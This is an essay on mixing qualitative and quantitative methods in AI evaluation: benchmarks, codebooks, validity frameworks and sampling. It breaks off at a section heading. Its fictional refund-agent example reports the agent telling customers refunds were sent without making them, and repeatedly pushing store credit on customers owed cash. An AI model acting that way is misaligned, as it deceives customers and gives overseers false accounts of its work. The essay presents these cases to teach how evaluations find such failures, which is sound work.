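# Combining Qualitative and Quantitative Methods in AI Evaluation

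## Qualitative and quantitative methods, and how AI systems are usually evaluated

People evaluate AI systems to find out what they do and how well they do it. Quantitative methods assign numbers or counts to whatever is being studied and analyze them statistically. Qualitative methods examine what something means, what kind of thing it is, and its context, for example through close reading, observation or interviews. A mixed-methods study uses both and connects their results to answer one question. Sociologists and health researchers have long used all three approaches, while AI researchers rely mostly on quantitative methods, above all benchmarks.

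A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a groove in a surface that served as a reference point for measuring height. In AI, the reference is usually a dataset that pairs each input with the desired output. A metric then summarizes a system's performance, usually as a single number.

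### One agent, two evaluations

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. An agent is a language model (a program that produces text, like the ones behind chatbots) with access to tools, so that it can take a series of actions and adapt to the results. Here the tools are the shop's order database and payment system. The shop and its figures are fictional, but the set-up follows *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One of the guide's examples is a refund for a frustrated customer.

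The shop writes 200 tasks. In each one, a second language model plays a customer with a complaint, and the agent handles it. A short program then checks the shop's records to see whether the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded the right amount. The program cannot assess whether the agent explained itself clearly, so a language model used as a judge grades the conversation against written criteria. The agent passes a task if it passes every check. It passes 164 of the 200, a pass rate of 82%. The shop can easily repeat the test and compare the result with that of next month's version or a competitor's model.

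Then someone who used to work on the refund desk reads the transcripts. A transcript, also called a log, is the full record of a run: the messages, the tool calls and any visible reasoning. She reads all 36 failures and a random 40 of the passes, and writes a note on each. In 14 of the failures, the agent told the customer that the money was on its way but never called the payment tool. In 9, it could not find the order because the customer had typed the order number with a hyphen. In another 8, the customer asked halfway through for an exchange instead, the agent arranged one, and the checking program marked the task as failed because no refund had gone out. The last 5 have little in common. In 6 of the 40 passes, the agent repeatedly offered store credit before mentioning that the customer could have cash, which nobody had thought to check for.

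Her labels, such as "refund claimed but not made", are codes. In research on text and behavior, a code is a label for a type of passage or action, unrelated to computer code. If she writes down the labels with a definition, examples and counterexamples for each, she has a codebook that a second reader can work from.

In thematic analysis, analysts look for recurring patterns of meaning in coded material. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, gives a small example in *Qualitative evaluation*. He had asked people involved in a project on reproducing experiments what they thought influenced reproducibility. One answered "Small Sample Size", another "Number of subjects is important", and he annotated both with the same theme. When he counted the themes, the most common by far was guidelines and training. Larger studies follow a longer routine. *Views on dementia among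 informal caregivers of people with dementia*, a review of earlier qualitative studies, uses the six steps of the psychologists Braun and Clarke: getting to know the data, generating codes, creating themes, reviewing them, defining and naming them, and writing the report.

The shop would have to ask customers why some of them took the store credit, because the transcripts don't show their reasons. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher works from a list of topics and open questions, and follows up on unexpected points the other person raises. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* (Busetto, Wick and Gumbinger, 2020) cites an Australian study of why patients from Aboriginal communities came late, or not at all, to specialist hospital services. Interviews with patients and staff showed that transport was one of the main obstacles; some towns had no bus to the hospital.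 A statistical study could have tested that explanation only if someone had already suspected it.

### Where the line between the methods runs

Aspers and Corte (2019), in *What is Qualitative in Qualitative Research*, reviewed 89 texts that use or try to define the term and found no definition that satisfied them. They propose that qualitative research makes new distinctions as it goes along, while quantitative research keeps the categories it started with. A researcher who compares the wages of men and women, for example, takes "man", "woman" and "wage" as given, and they don't change during the study. Busetto and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that qualitative data are words and quantitative data are numbers, which is enough to sort papers but misses this difference. The model case for Aspers and Corte is Howard Becker's interview study of marijuana users. Becker had been reading theories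 that explained drug use by a person's psychological make-up, but he developed three stages of learning from what users told him: how to smoke, how to recognize the effects, and how to enjoy them.

By this criterion, the language model that judges the agent's explanations does quantitative work. It reads only text, but it applies fixed criteria and returns a pass or a fail. The former clerk's reading is qualitative, even though it ends in the figures 14, 9, 8 and 5, because she classified what she read before she counted.

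Every count, including the original 82%, depends on how cases are classified, so the same agent behavior can produce different success rates. If an exchange that the customer asked for counts as a success, the agent succeeded in 172 cases, or 86%. If pushing store credit on someone entitled to cash also counts as a failure, the 6 in 40 suggest about 25 more failures among the 164 passes. The rate then drops from 86% to around 74%, with a wide margin of error because the sample is small.

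Bartolo and Thomas (2022), in *Qualitative humanities research is crucial to AI*, discuss the harder case of testing whether a hiring or lending system is biased. An analyst might compare the system's performance across racial groups, but somebody has to have put people into those groups, and a census record, a police officer's guess and an annotator's label may not agree. Bartolo and Thomas quote the Harvard social scientist Gary King: "All research is qualitative; some is also quantitative." This goes a little far. Aspers and Corte make the more measured claim that quantitative research has "frequent and necessary qualitative elements", for instance when researchers develop their questions and construct their variables. A further problem is validity, or whether the resulting numbers capture the idea that people care about.

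AI researchers use "qualitative" and "quantitative" in different ways. Eriksson and colleagues call a benchmark quantitative if it runs without human intervention and qualitative if people take part, for example as judges or as "red teamers" who try to provoke bad behavior. *SPHERE* (2025), a template for reporting evaluations of systems that people use, classifies ratings on a numerical scale as quantitative and interviews as qualitative. The *SPHERE* division is more useful. Human raters alone do not make an evaluation qualitative, because a person who rates a reply four out of five is choosing from categories that somebody else set.

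### Anecdotes and systematic analysis

Qualitative evidence is more than screenshots of a chatbot's absurd answers, though the two are easy to confuse because both consist of words. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two ways to justify the claim that a model has an ability such as mathematics. One is to ask it some questions and form an impression, and the other is to run a benchmark. The paper fairly criticizes impressions as neither very scalable nor scientific, but there are more than these two ways to support such a claim.

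This argument is familiar in health research. Greenhalgh and Taylor (1997) open *How to read a paper*, an introduction for doctors, with the epidemiologist Nick Black's observation that people more readily accept a finding as fact when it includes a number. *Patients' and carers' experiences of interacting with home haemodialysis technology*, a qualitative study, reports that many regard such research as "unscientific and anecdotal". The usual reply is that qualitative analysis can also follow rules, and Greenhalgh and Taylor ask for "explicit, systematic, and reproducible methods".

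An analyst who works this way can tell a skeptical reader how she chose and coded her cases and how she checked the result. The former clerk read every failure and a random sample of the passes, so she can say that the agent pushes store credit and give a rough idea of how often. If she had picked the 40 strangest conversations, she could have said only that it happens. Busetto and colleagues note that most qualitative studies choose their cases deliberately, to cover every variant that may matter, and that researchers stop collecting when new cases add nothing new, a point called saturation. Such a sample is good for discovering kinds of failure but not for estimating how common they are.

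The same paper recommends that at least two people code the material, especially at the beginning, and compare their results. Researchers should also test their questions on a few people first, and may go back to interviewees to ask whether the account is right. They should tell the reader about anything in their own background that could have affected what people said.

Hand-picked outputs come with none of this. Reiter remarks that researchers sometimes just find interesting comments and report them, and *SPHERE*'s rules for classifying papers explicitly exclude lists of examples from qualitative analysis. Still, a single authentic transcript in which a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice proves that the chatbot can do so, and Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, argues that a medical model with harmful output in 0.1% of cases is unacceptable even if the other 99.9% are good. The transcript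 does not show how common the failure is or what triggers it.

### How far AI evaluation relies on scores

Quantitative evaluation came late to language technology. According to Reiter, none of the 25 papers at the 1990 international conference on natural language generation (NLG) contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. They relied on linguistic or engineering arguments instead. By 2026, researchers in the field were all expected to run experiments, and Reiter describes its evaluation as "almost always quantitative". Researchers do analyze errors and participants' written comments, but they use interviews, focus groups and thematic analysis less often.

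*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) gives figures on where the scores come from. Wang used a language model to classify 14,767 papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduced or substantially updated a benchmark or similar resource. The table compares the papers from January to August 2024 with those from the same months of 2026.

| What produces the score | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
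| Comparison with a reference answer, or another metric | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| Running the output, or checking the state of the environment | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| A language model as judge | 25.8% | 40.3% |
| Human judges | 9.8% | 4.7% |

One benchmark can use several of these, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The number of papers with human judges rose from roughly 165 to 270, but their share fell because the total number of papers more than tripled. The labels deserve some caution, since Wang checked a sample for whether the papers belonged in the collection (99 of 100 did) but not for whether the model had labelled their scoring methods correctly. The figures also cannot give the share of AI evaluation that is qualitative, because the collection includes only papers that contain a way of scoring. They do show that models do a growing share of the judging, and Reiter complains that many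 researchers use such judges without checking that they work for the case in hand.

Eriksson and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that focus on the shortcomings of benchmarks. More than half date from 2023 or later. The review groups the criticisms into nine categories, including poor documentation of test data, benchmarks that do not measure what their makers claim, tests remote from the settings in which people use AI, commercial pressure, and gaming. The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in several places, including the classification of general-purpose models with systemic risks.

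In several of the cases, a model scored well for the wrong reason. One model predicted collapsed lungs from X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to detect the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, performance fell by more than 20%. In 2023, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming-contest problems from before September 5, 2021, but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. Other cases involved unclear concepts, as when four benchmarks for fairness in language processing left terms such as "stereotype" unspecified. A comparison of medical benchmarks with clinicians' stated needs found no benchmarks for the most urgently requested tasks.

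The complaint most relevant to the refund agent is that benchmarks often reveal little or nothing about the particular ways a model makes mistakes. Evaluators can easily pick the model with the highest score, but they need other evidence to know when and why it fails.

Eriksson and colleagues collected criticisms by starting from well-cited critical papers and following the citations, so their review does not show how common each problem is among benchmarks. They also exclude qualitative methods because, they argue, these invite a different set of criticisms. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) have since measured the rate of one of the nine problems, poor documentation. In *Evaluation Cards*, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and then audited about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Reports typically give only a model, a benchmark name and a score.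 In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report omitted at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, and for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. The audit covers only what people disclose, so a poorly documented score may still be correct.

### Guidance on qualitative evaluation

Researchers were calling for more qualitative work in AI before there were instructions for doing it. In *Qualitative Analysis for Human Centered AI*, Papakyriakopoulos, Watkins and colleagues (2021) argued that interviews with users and similar research should inform the choice of data, variables and objectives in machine learning, but they conceded in their conclusion that they had given no concrete direction on how to do this. Reiter, whose medical colleagues had been telling him to do more qualitative evaluation, wrote in October 2024 that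 there were several guides to good quantitative evaluation of generated text, but that he was "not aware of any guides to qualitative evaluation" in his specialty or in natural language processing generally.

Reiter's post describes two exercises by his student Mengxuan Sun that show what an open format can add. Sun asked people to rate and annotate language-model summaries of medical data, and they marked Americanisms, wrong web addresses and misreported laboratory results. She also ran three focus groups, which are moderated group discussions, with about eight people in each. The participants were patients and caregivers, clinicians, health-service IT staff and computer scientists. Almost all the patients in the focus groups said they would struggle to trust GPT. The rating exercise had limited people to the tasks in its instructions, and the researchers, by Reiter's account, had not paid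 enough attention to trust.

Practical instructions have appeared since, many of them from people who build products. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025, revised September 2026) borrow their procedure from qualitative research. Someone who knows the subject writes free-form notes on at least 30 transcripts. The notes are then grouped into a list of failure types, and the analyst counts the failures of each type. An AI agent then searches the remaining transcripts for likely further instances, and the analyst accepts or rejects its suggestions until new transcripts stop changing the list. Husain and Shankar consider about 100 varied transcripts a sensible working pool. Anthropic tells teams to read transcripts routinely, but acknowledges that the work is slow, does not scale, and suffers when reviewers tire or disagree. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*,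 Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) try to automate the error analysis itself.

All of this guidance is about reading what a system produced, and it offers little help to someone planning interviews. It also sometimes conflicts with older practice. Husain and Shankar would prefer to have one person, a "benevolent dictator", take the notes, whereas Busetto and colleagues want at least two coders until the codes have a shared meaning. One reader is faster, and a shop can decide for itself what a good refund conversation looks like. But one reader's judgment is weak evidence for a public claim that a system demeans a group of people, because careful readers can disagree about the same transcript.

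## Why measuring a contested concept takes both kinds of method

When two careful readers disagree about whether a transcript demeans a group, one of them may have misread it, or they may mean different things by "demean". Political scientists have the same trouble with "democracy". In that field, *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides the path from an idea to a measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by the word. The systematized concept is the particular meaning a researcher adopts, usually as an explicit definition. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases against that definition, and scores are the results.

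Adcock and Collier give the example of a researcher who scores Mexico before 2000, when a single party dominated its politics, 5 out of 10 for democracy. A critic of the score may think that the scale does not fit the researcher's definition, which is a problem of validity, or that the definition leaves out something essential to democracy. Adcock and Collier treat the second objection as a dispute about concepts, which needs its own arguments.

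Sorting countries into democracies and non-democracies is a form of scoring, just as rating them on a 100-point scale is. Adcock and Collier hold both to the same standard, which is that the scores must capture the ideas in the definition. They cite Pamela Paxton, who found that several prominent scholars included universal suffrage in their definition of democracy but used indicators that considered only whether men could vote. When she took women's suffrage into account, the scores changed substantially.

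Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt this scheme to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. They replace "indicators" at the third level with measurement instruments, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules, and they describe four processes:

- Systematization narrows the background concept to a definition tied to things that people can observe.
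- Operationalization turns the definition into instruments.
- Application uses the instruments on a set of data.
- Interrogation checks the instruments and the measurements for validity, and may send the researchers back to an earlier step.

Wallach and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, say only that measurement can involve both qualitative and quantitative approaches. A stronger claim, that measuring a contested concept requires both, follows from their framework if four premises hold:

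1. Many of the things people want to know about AI systems involve contested concepts.
2. Before measuring a contested concept, someone has to choose one of its meanings and tie it to something observable, which is qualitative work.
3. Checking whether the measurements capture that meaning takes both interpretation and statistics.
4. Saying how much of the concept a system shows takes counting and statistical inference.

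### Premise 1: many of the concepts are contested

Some concepts have a single accepted definition, such as Adcock and Collier's example of the triangle, but "hallucination" has several. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) note in *Rigor in AI* that researchers use the word for output that is nonsensical, output that contains factual errors, and output that goes beyond the model's input or its training data. If a model summarizes a news story and adds a true fact that the story did not mention, it has hallucinated by the third definition but not by the second. "Hate speech" can also mean different things, including speech that promotes violence and speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing, according to an earlier workshop paper by the Microsoft group, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024).

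A large review suggests that these examples are not unusual. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, and the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. That figure is approximate, because the reviewers agreed only moderately with each other on a sample of 46 papers that they coded twice. Contested definitions were common in work on alignment, such as benchmarks meant to measure "harmlessness". Other benchmarks test simpler abilities, like finding a route across a two-dimensional map. The premise that the concept is contested therefore holds for a large part of AI evaluation, but not all of it.

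### Premise 2: choosing a meaning is qualitative work

The main example in the 2025 paper is a company that wants to know how much its chatbot demeans social groups. The background concept covers every social group and everything that anyone might call demeaning. The researchers first select groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Then they select a definition of demeaning text, such as text that has "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity.

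This definition is still too general to show what demeaning text looks like. So the researchers consult work in social psychology, sociolinguistics and anthropology, and find that scholars often identify demeaning text by its linguistic patterns. A writer may equate a group with an animal, an object or a disease, recommend treating its members like animals, or describe them as having the qualities of an object.

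Up to this point the work is qualitative. The researchers are drawing distinctions between kinds of text, and no count can settle whether a comparison to furniture belongs in the concept. Numbers enter when they define an indicator for each pattern, namely how often it occurs in an output, and a rule for combining the indicators. Wallach and colleagues simply add them up. With K patterns, and with n₁ standing for the number of times the first one occurs, the score of one output is

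n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K

and the score of a set of outputs is the sum of the individual scores. An output that calls workers over 40 "dinosaurs" once and "dead weight" twice scores 1 + 2 = 3. The arithmetic is trivial, but someone has to defend what it implies. By this rule, two remarks about dead weight are worse than one proposal to keep people in cages.

Next, the researchers operationalize the definition, for example by hiring annotators. Sociolinguists are good at recognizing the patterns, and members of the groups have experience that others lack. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, are probably cheapest but may need more training. All of them need guidelines, in effect a codebook, that describe the patterns and how each can appear in different contexts. Writing the guidelines is qualitative work. Pilot studies use both kinds of method, because the researchers can count disagreements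 between annotators and then read the disputed outputs to see what is ambiguous.

In the 2024 version, Wallach and colleagues suggest a classifier, a program trained to label text, that records only whether each pattern is present. It would give the output about older workers two positive labels, one for the animal and one for the object, while the annotators' total is 3. Both instruments use the same list of patterns, so a reader who sees only the results could easily mistake them for the same measurement.

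In the application step, the annotators read the chatbot's outputs, record the patterns and count them. This step is mainly quantitative by Aspers and Corte's criterion, because the categories no longer change. The annotators still have to do some interpretation, since "she's a machine" can be an insult or a compliment.

When researchers don't explicitly choose what a concept means, annotators make the choice for them. In two widely used stereotype benchmarks, crowdworkers had to decide whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. Wallach and colleagues believe that AI researchers often go straight from a background concept to an instrument in this way. Their complaint is mostly about definitions that are too general to connect with anything observable. The finding that 78.2% of benchmark articles contain a definition doesn't necessarily contradict them, because it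 doesn't separate these general definitions from precise ones.

Researchers could also try to avoid the choice by relying on data alone. Latent factor models, which psychologists use to study human abilities, look for a few underlying factors that would explain a large table of test scores. When researchers apply them to language models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the resulting "capabilities" are often proxies for model size. The thesis therefore includes size in the statistical model as a separate influence on capabilities. On results from a public leaderboard, this removed the dominant factor and improved the fit. This statistical fix depended on someone recognizing that size is not an ability.

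Adcock and Collier describe a similar case from the study of democracy. Kenneth Bollen had four indicators of political liberties and four of democratic rule, and the indicators did not separate into two dimensions in the data. He combined them in one overall measure but kept the two ideas distinct. Countries may tend to have both or neither, but freedom of the press and fair elections are still different things.

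### Premise 3: checking validity takes interpretation and statistics

A contested concept has no agreed set of correct answers to check against, so researchers have to gather indirect evidence that their measurements capture it. Wallach and colleagues describe seven "lenses" for doing so. The table gives one test for each lens, adapted from their demeaning-text example.

| Lens | A test | What it takes |
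| --- | --- | --- |
| Face validity: does the measure look reasonable? | Show the definition and guidelines to a colleague, who may notice that they omit common slurs. | Interpretation |
| Content validity: does it cover the concept and nothing else? | Ask members of the groups what is missing. People with disabilities may name the word "inspirational". | Interpretation |
| Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures of the concept? | Compare the annotators' counts with those of a classifier trained on the same patterns. | Both |
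| Discriminant validity: does it differ from measures of other concepts? | Compare the scores with scores for hostile or negative text. | Both |
| Predictive validity: does it predict related facts outside the definition? | Use the score of each output to predict whether the user's prompt mentioned one of the groups. | Statistics |
| Hypothesis validity: does it confirm what people already know? | Check whether demeaning outputs, as measured, are a common source of user complaints. | Statistics |
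| Consequential validity: what does the measuring lead to? | Find out whether a filter based on the scores blocks people who want help writing about their own lives. | Both |

The discriminant test shows why a correlation is not enough. Demeaning text is often hostile, so the two sets of scores should partly overlap. Researchers can calculate the overlap, but they need to understand both concepts to judge how much to expect. In the consequential test, they can count the blocked requests, but they have to read them to know which ones the filter should have let through.

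Even the tests marked "statistics" rely on prior knowledge, such as the belief that demeaning text leads to complaints. They can still reveal things that the other tests miss. Some political scientists score democracy as a yes or a no and others score it by degrees, and because the two kinds of measure correlate strongly, a convergent test gives little reason to prefer either. Zachary Elkins used both to test the hypothesis that democracies do not fight one another. The graded measure strongly supported it, while the yes-or-no measure gave no statistically significant support. If the hypothesis is true, the graded measure is the better one. Adcock and Collier warn that researchers cannot then use the measure as evidence for the same hypothesis. Likewise, a company that validated its scores against user complaints could not then cite those scores as evidence that demeaning text causes complaints.

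Close reading finds other errors. Some civilian governments in Central and South America had won reasonably free elections, but the military kept control of parts of policy. These governments scored well on measures based on electoral procedure, which scholars who knew the countries found implausible. The scholars added to the definition of democracy the condition that an elected government must actually have the power to rule. Statistical work on the same subject uncovered a bias in a well-known set of ratings, which favored Catholic countries and traditional monarchies. Adcock and Collier think case-by-case reading could have led to some of the same conclusions, but the statistical model also estimated how large the bias was across many countries.

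If a test fails, either the definition or the instrument may be at fault. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a second instrument built on the same definition. If the classifier's scores correlate with complaints but the annotators' scores do not, the researchers should probably check the annotation first.

The two frameworks differ on what content validity covers. Adcock and Collier ask only whether the indicator captures the systematized concept. Wallach and colleagues also ask whether the systematized concept captures the important parts of the background concept, so they want to hear from members of the groups. In the narrower usage, a measure can be valid for a definition that most people would reject, so readers should check the definition before relying on a benchmark described as "valid". Adcock and Collier also avoid the term "face validity" because they found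 too many meanings for it. They regard all validity tests as different kinds of evidence about a single question.

### A harder case: mathematical reasoning

People disagree about what mathematical reasoning is, even though a program can often check the answer. Wallach and colleagues point out that the benchmark MATH refers to "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath is about what AI might contribute to mathematical research. ReasonEval examines the steps of a solution, including whether any are redundant. A system that reaches the right answer by a faulty derivation scores well when the answer is graded but badly when the steps are.

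The validity tests also apply here. Wallach and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models' scores on numerical problems varied with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well a model solves problems with awkward numbers.

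Olteanu and colleagues contrast the claim that a system can accurately solve linear algebra questions from a textbook with the claim that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning. Someone might base either claim on the same high score. Choosing between them requires knowing what "expert-level" means and whether the questions cover it, which checking the answers again would not reveal.

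Whether conceptual work is needed thus depends on the claim. Claiming that a system reasons well requires a theory of reasoning, but reporting only the percentage of questions it answered correctly on a fixed exam, or checking whether a given proof is correct, does not.

### Premise 4: saying how much takes statistics

Adcock and Collier wrote mainly about scoring a given set of countries. An evaluator of a chatbot must first decide which outputs to score, because the chatbot can produce any number of them. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the Wallach papers, extend the framework to cover this choice in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024). They describe a measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population, and they want researchers to define and operationalize the amount,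 the instances and the population as carefully as the concept.

Their example is ChatSearch, a fictional search engine that answers in conversation. Red-teamers have shown that it can produce stereotypes, and the product team now wants to know how often it does so in typical use. Suppose, with invented figures, that the red-teamers got a stereotype in 300 of 1,000 attempts, or 30%, and annotators found 4 in a random sample of 2,000 ordinary responses, or 0.2%. A report that gave 30% as the rate for ordinary users would be wrong by a factor of 150. The 0.2% is also uncertain. Even if the annotators made no mistakes, sampling error alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.5%.

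In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, labeling the 2,000 responses is descriptive reasoning about particular instances, and generalizing from those labels to all typical use is inferential reasoning about a population. Statisticians have established methods for generalizing, including ways to correct for a sample that does not match the population. If the estimate is too imprecise, the team can change the sampling or revise the annotation procedure.

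The statistics also depend on choices about meaning. The reply "Yes, most of them are" may be harmless or a stereotype, depending on the question, so the team has to decide whether an instance is a response alone or a response together with the query. It also has to decide which population to sample. Typical use suits estimates of what users will encounter, while adversarial use may be more helpful for developing safeguards. If the product has not been released, there is no typical use to sample. Queries from another product are a poor substitute, because what users type depends on the system's previous reply. Some researchers simulate users instead, but then they have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

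The amount also depends on how researchers average. Olteanu and colleagues use the example of recommender systems, whose accuracy researchers can average over ratings, users or items. The choice sometimes changes which system scores highest. For ChatSearch, averaging over responses gives heavy users more weight than averaging over users does.

Showing that ChatSearch can produce a stereotype at all does not require any of this, and a political scientist does not need a sample to classify one country as a democracy. Adcock and Collier would call that classification a measurement, whereas Wallach and colleagues write that measurements are "necessarily quantitative". The two views are closer than they sound, because Wallach and colleagues include nominal scales, which consist only of categories. Some scholars go further and deny that interpretation is measurement at all. The premise holds for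 claims about how much or how often, which are the usual subject of benchmarks.

Benchmark developers often neglect the quantitative side as well. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 12.3% drew their tasks exclusively from easily available datasets.

### Objections

One objection Wallach and colleagues have heard is that current evaluations have flaws but more or less work, and that everybody uses them. They reply that "more or less" is no longer enough when so many people depend on these systems, and that a common framework would make it easier to see which results are comparable. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of validity. The other benchmarks may still be valid, and a rough test may be good enough for a developer checking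 whether this week's version is worse than last week's. But such a test is little use for deciding whether a system is safe to deploy, since nobody can say what its score stands for.

Other researchers already compare their instruments with labeled datasets and consider that sufficient. Wallach and colleagues call this a very narrow idea of validity. It is sometimes enough, as when survey researchers use official records to check whether people really voted. But there are no official records of demeaning text, only labels from people who had their own understanding of "demeaning." A classifier that reproduces those labels perfectly also reproduces any mistake in the definition behind them.

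A third group objects that AI evaluation is not social science. Wallach and colleagues answer that people use these systems for human tasks, so the relevant concepts are bound up with society. That is convincing for stereotypes but less so for mathematics. Another of their examples, regurgitation, provides a better answer. A model regurgitates when it repeats parts of its training data. Researchers have to decide whether repeating 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) is enough or whether it takes 50, and whether a translation counts, even though the concept sounds purely technical. These decisions can matter in disputes about copyright and privacy. The framework is useful because the concept is open to dispute, whether or not it concerns society. Using the framework does not require borrowing the social sciences' own instruments, and Wallach and colleagues specifically warn against giving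 AI systems tests designed for humans without careful adaptation.

Olteanu and colleagues argue that AI research equates rigor with the correct use of mathematical, statistical and computational methods. They propose six kinds of rigor, of which this methodological rigor is one. Epistemic rigor concerns the background knowledge a study relies on, normative rigor concerns the values and norms that influence it, and conceptual rigor concerns the clarity of its concepts. Reporting rigor concerns how researchers present their findings, and interpretative rigor concerns what they infer from them. The paper's examples include research that tries to predict character or criminality from photographs of faces. Even flawless statistics would not make such a study sound, because it assumes that looks reveal character, an idea rooted in the discredited practice of physiognomy.

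The most practical objection is the amount of work involved. Wallach and colleagues concede that getting AI researchers to adopt the framework will be a lot of work, but point out that changing the status quo will be a lot of work in any case. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do some of it. They had OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, write systematized concepts for hate-based rhetoric and for digital empathy. In one version, o3 worked from a single prompt, and in the other, several agents reviewed the literature, simulated a panel of experts, and then drafted and criticized the result. For comparison, the researchers put a definition from a published paper into the same format. One expert per concept graded all three versions from 1 to 5.

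On hate-based rhetoric, all three definitions got a 1 for clarity, but o3's drafts scored higher than the published definition for how finely they distinguished cases (3 against 1). On empathy, the single-prompt draft got a 4 for clarity and the multi-agent draft got a 1. The main weakness of o3's drafts was inconsistency. One defined the category "race/ethnicity" as "references to groups by race and ethnicity", and another reduced emotional support to a search for phrases like "here for you".

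Each concept had only one grader, and both graders were co-authors, so these scores are only a first indication. Newer models may also write better drafts. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the drafts lead to better annotation or save practitioners any time. Each expert spent about 15 hours grading, which suggests that drafts that take little effort to produce still take a lot of expert time to check. This checking is qualitative work, so AI assistance may reduce the effort such work takes without removing the need for it.

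### How much qualitative work the argument requires

The four premises support only the conclusion that anyone who claims to know how much of a contested concept a system shows has to reason about what the concept means, and has to count and draw inferences properly. They can reason about meaning without interviewing anyone. In the demeaning-text example, the researchers took their linguistic patterns from published work. Wallach and colleagues tell readers they "don't have to talk to social scientists", domain experts or affected people, but recommend doing so when the concept involves people and the stakes are high.

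The case for interviews or fieldwork also requires evidence that people outside the research team notice things the team would miss on its own and in the literature it reads. The objection to "inspirational" is the sort of thing they might notice, but one example cannot show how often this happens. There are few studies to draw on, and *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) notes that researchers have done little work on how to involve community members in defining what an evaluation measures. Consulting them also does not settle every dispute, since members of a group may disagree about what demeans them, and someone still has to choose between their views.

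The choice of method also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Wallach and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities and behaviors from its impacts, such as making users feel harmed. The online shop can define "pushes store credit" from transcripts and its own refund policy, then count how often the agent does it. To say that customers felt cheated, it has to ask them, though a questionnaire with a numerical scale might be enough.

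## Building a codebook and checking that people apply it alike

To count how often its refund agent pushes store credit, the shop needs a definition that a second person can apply without asking the former clerk what she meant. So far she has a phrase in her notes and a sense of which conversations it fits. Turning these into a codebook takes several rounds of reading and then a test of whether other people apply the codes the same way she does.

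### From free notes to fixed codes

The clerk already has free-form notes on the transcripts she read. Now she groups the notes that describe the same thing. "Keeps offering credit", "credit first, cash later" and "never mentions cash" could become one code or three, depending on which differences matter to the shop. For each code she writes an entry like this one:

| Part of the entry | Text |
| --- | --- |
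| Code | Pushes store credit |
| Definition | The customer is entitled to cash, and the agent offers store credit at least twice without having mentioned cash. |
| Example | The agent offers $40 in credit. The customer hesitates, and the agent offers credit again with a 5% bonus. |
| Counterexample | The customer asks for credit, and the agent confirms it twice. |
| Edge case | The agent names both options in one message, with credit first. Do not apply the code. |

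Readers rarely disagree about the obvious cases, so the last two rows will probably settle more disputes than the definition does.

The next step is a pilot, in which two people code the same material separately and compare the results. *Graphing the Everyday* (2026), a study of a system for eliciting people's daily routines, reports one. Two of the researchers wrote 27 codes for 221 statements from participant interviews, giving each code a definition, an example, and rules for what to include and exclude. Both then coded 20% of the statements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After discussing every disagreement and revising the definitions, they separately coded another 10%, with a kappa of 0.71. One of them then coded the rest while the other audited 29% of it, with a kappa of 0.79. The improvement is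 encouraging, but the 0.71 is a poor guide to how well any single code works, because 10% of 221 is only 22 statements, fewer than one per code.

The second round had to use new statements. *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, a teaching page from Virginia Tech, explains that an agreement figure is meaningful only if the coders label the material separately, before they discuss it. After two coders have discussed a batch, their agreement on it mostly reflects that discussion.

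When the pilot results are good enough, the team freezes the codebook and codes fresh material for the actual count. If the definitions kept changing, early and late transcripts would be coded under different rules. If a reader finds a new kind of failure after the freeze, the reader can save it for the next version, or the team can reopen the codebook and recode everything. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, a guide for health researchers, recommends keeping an audit trail of every change to the codebook and setting up a process for resolving disagreements.

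### Codes drawn from theory

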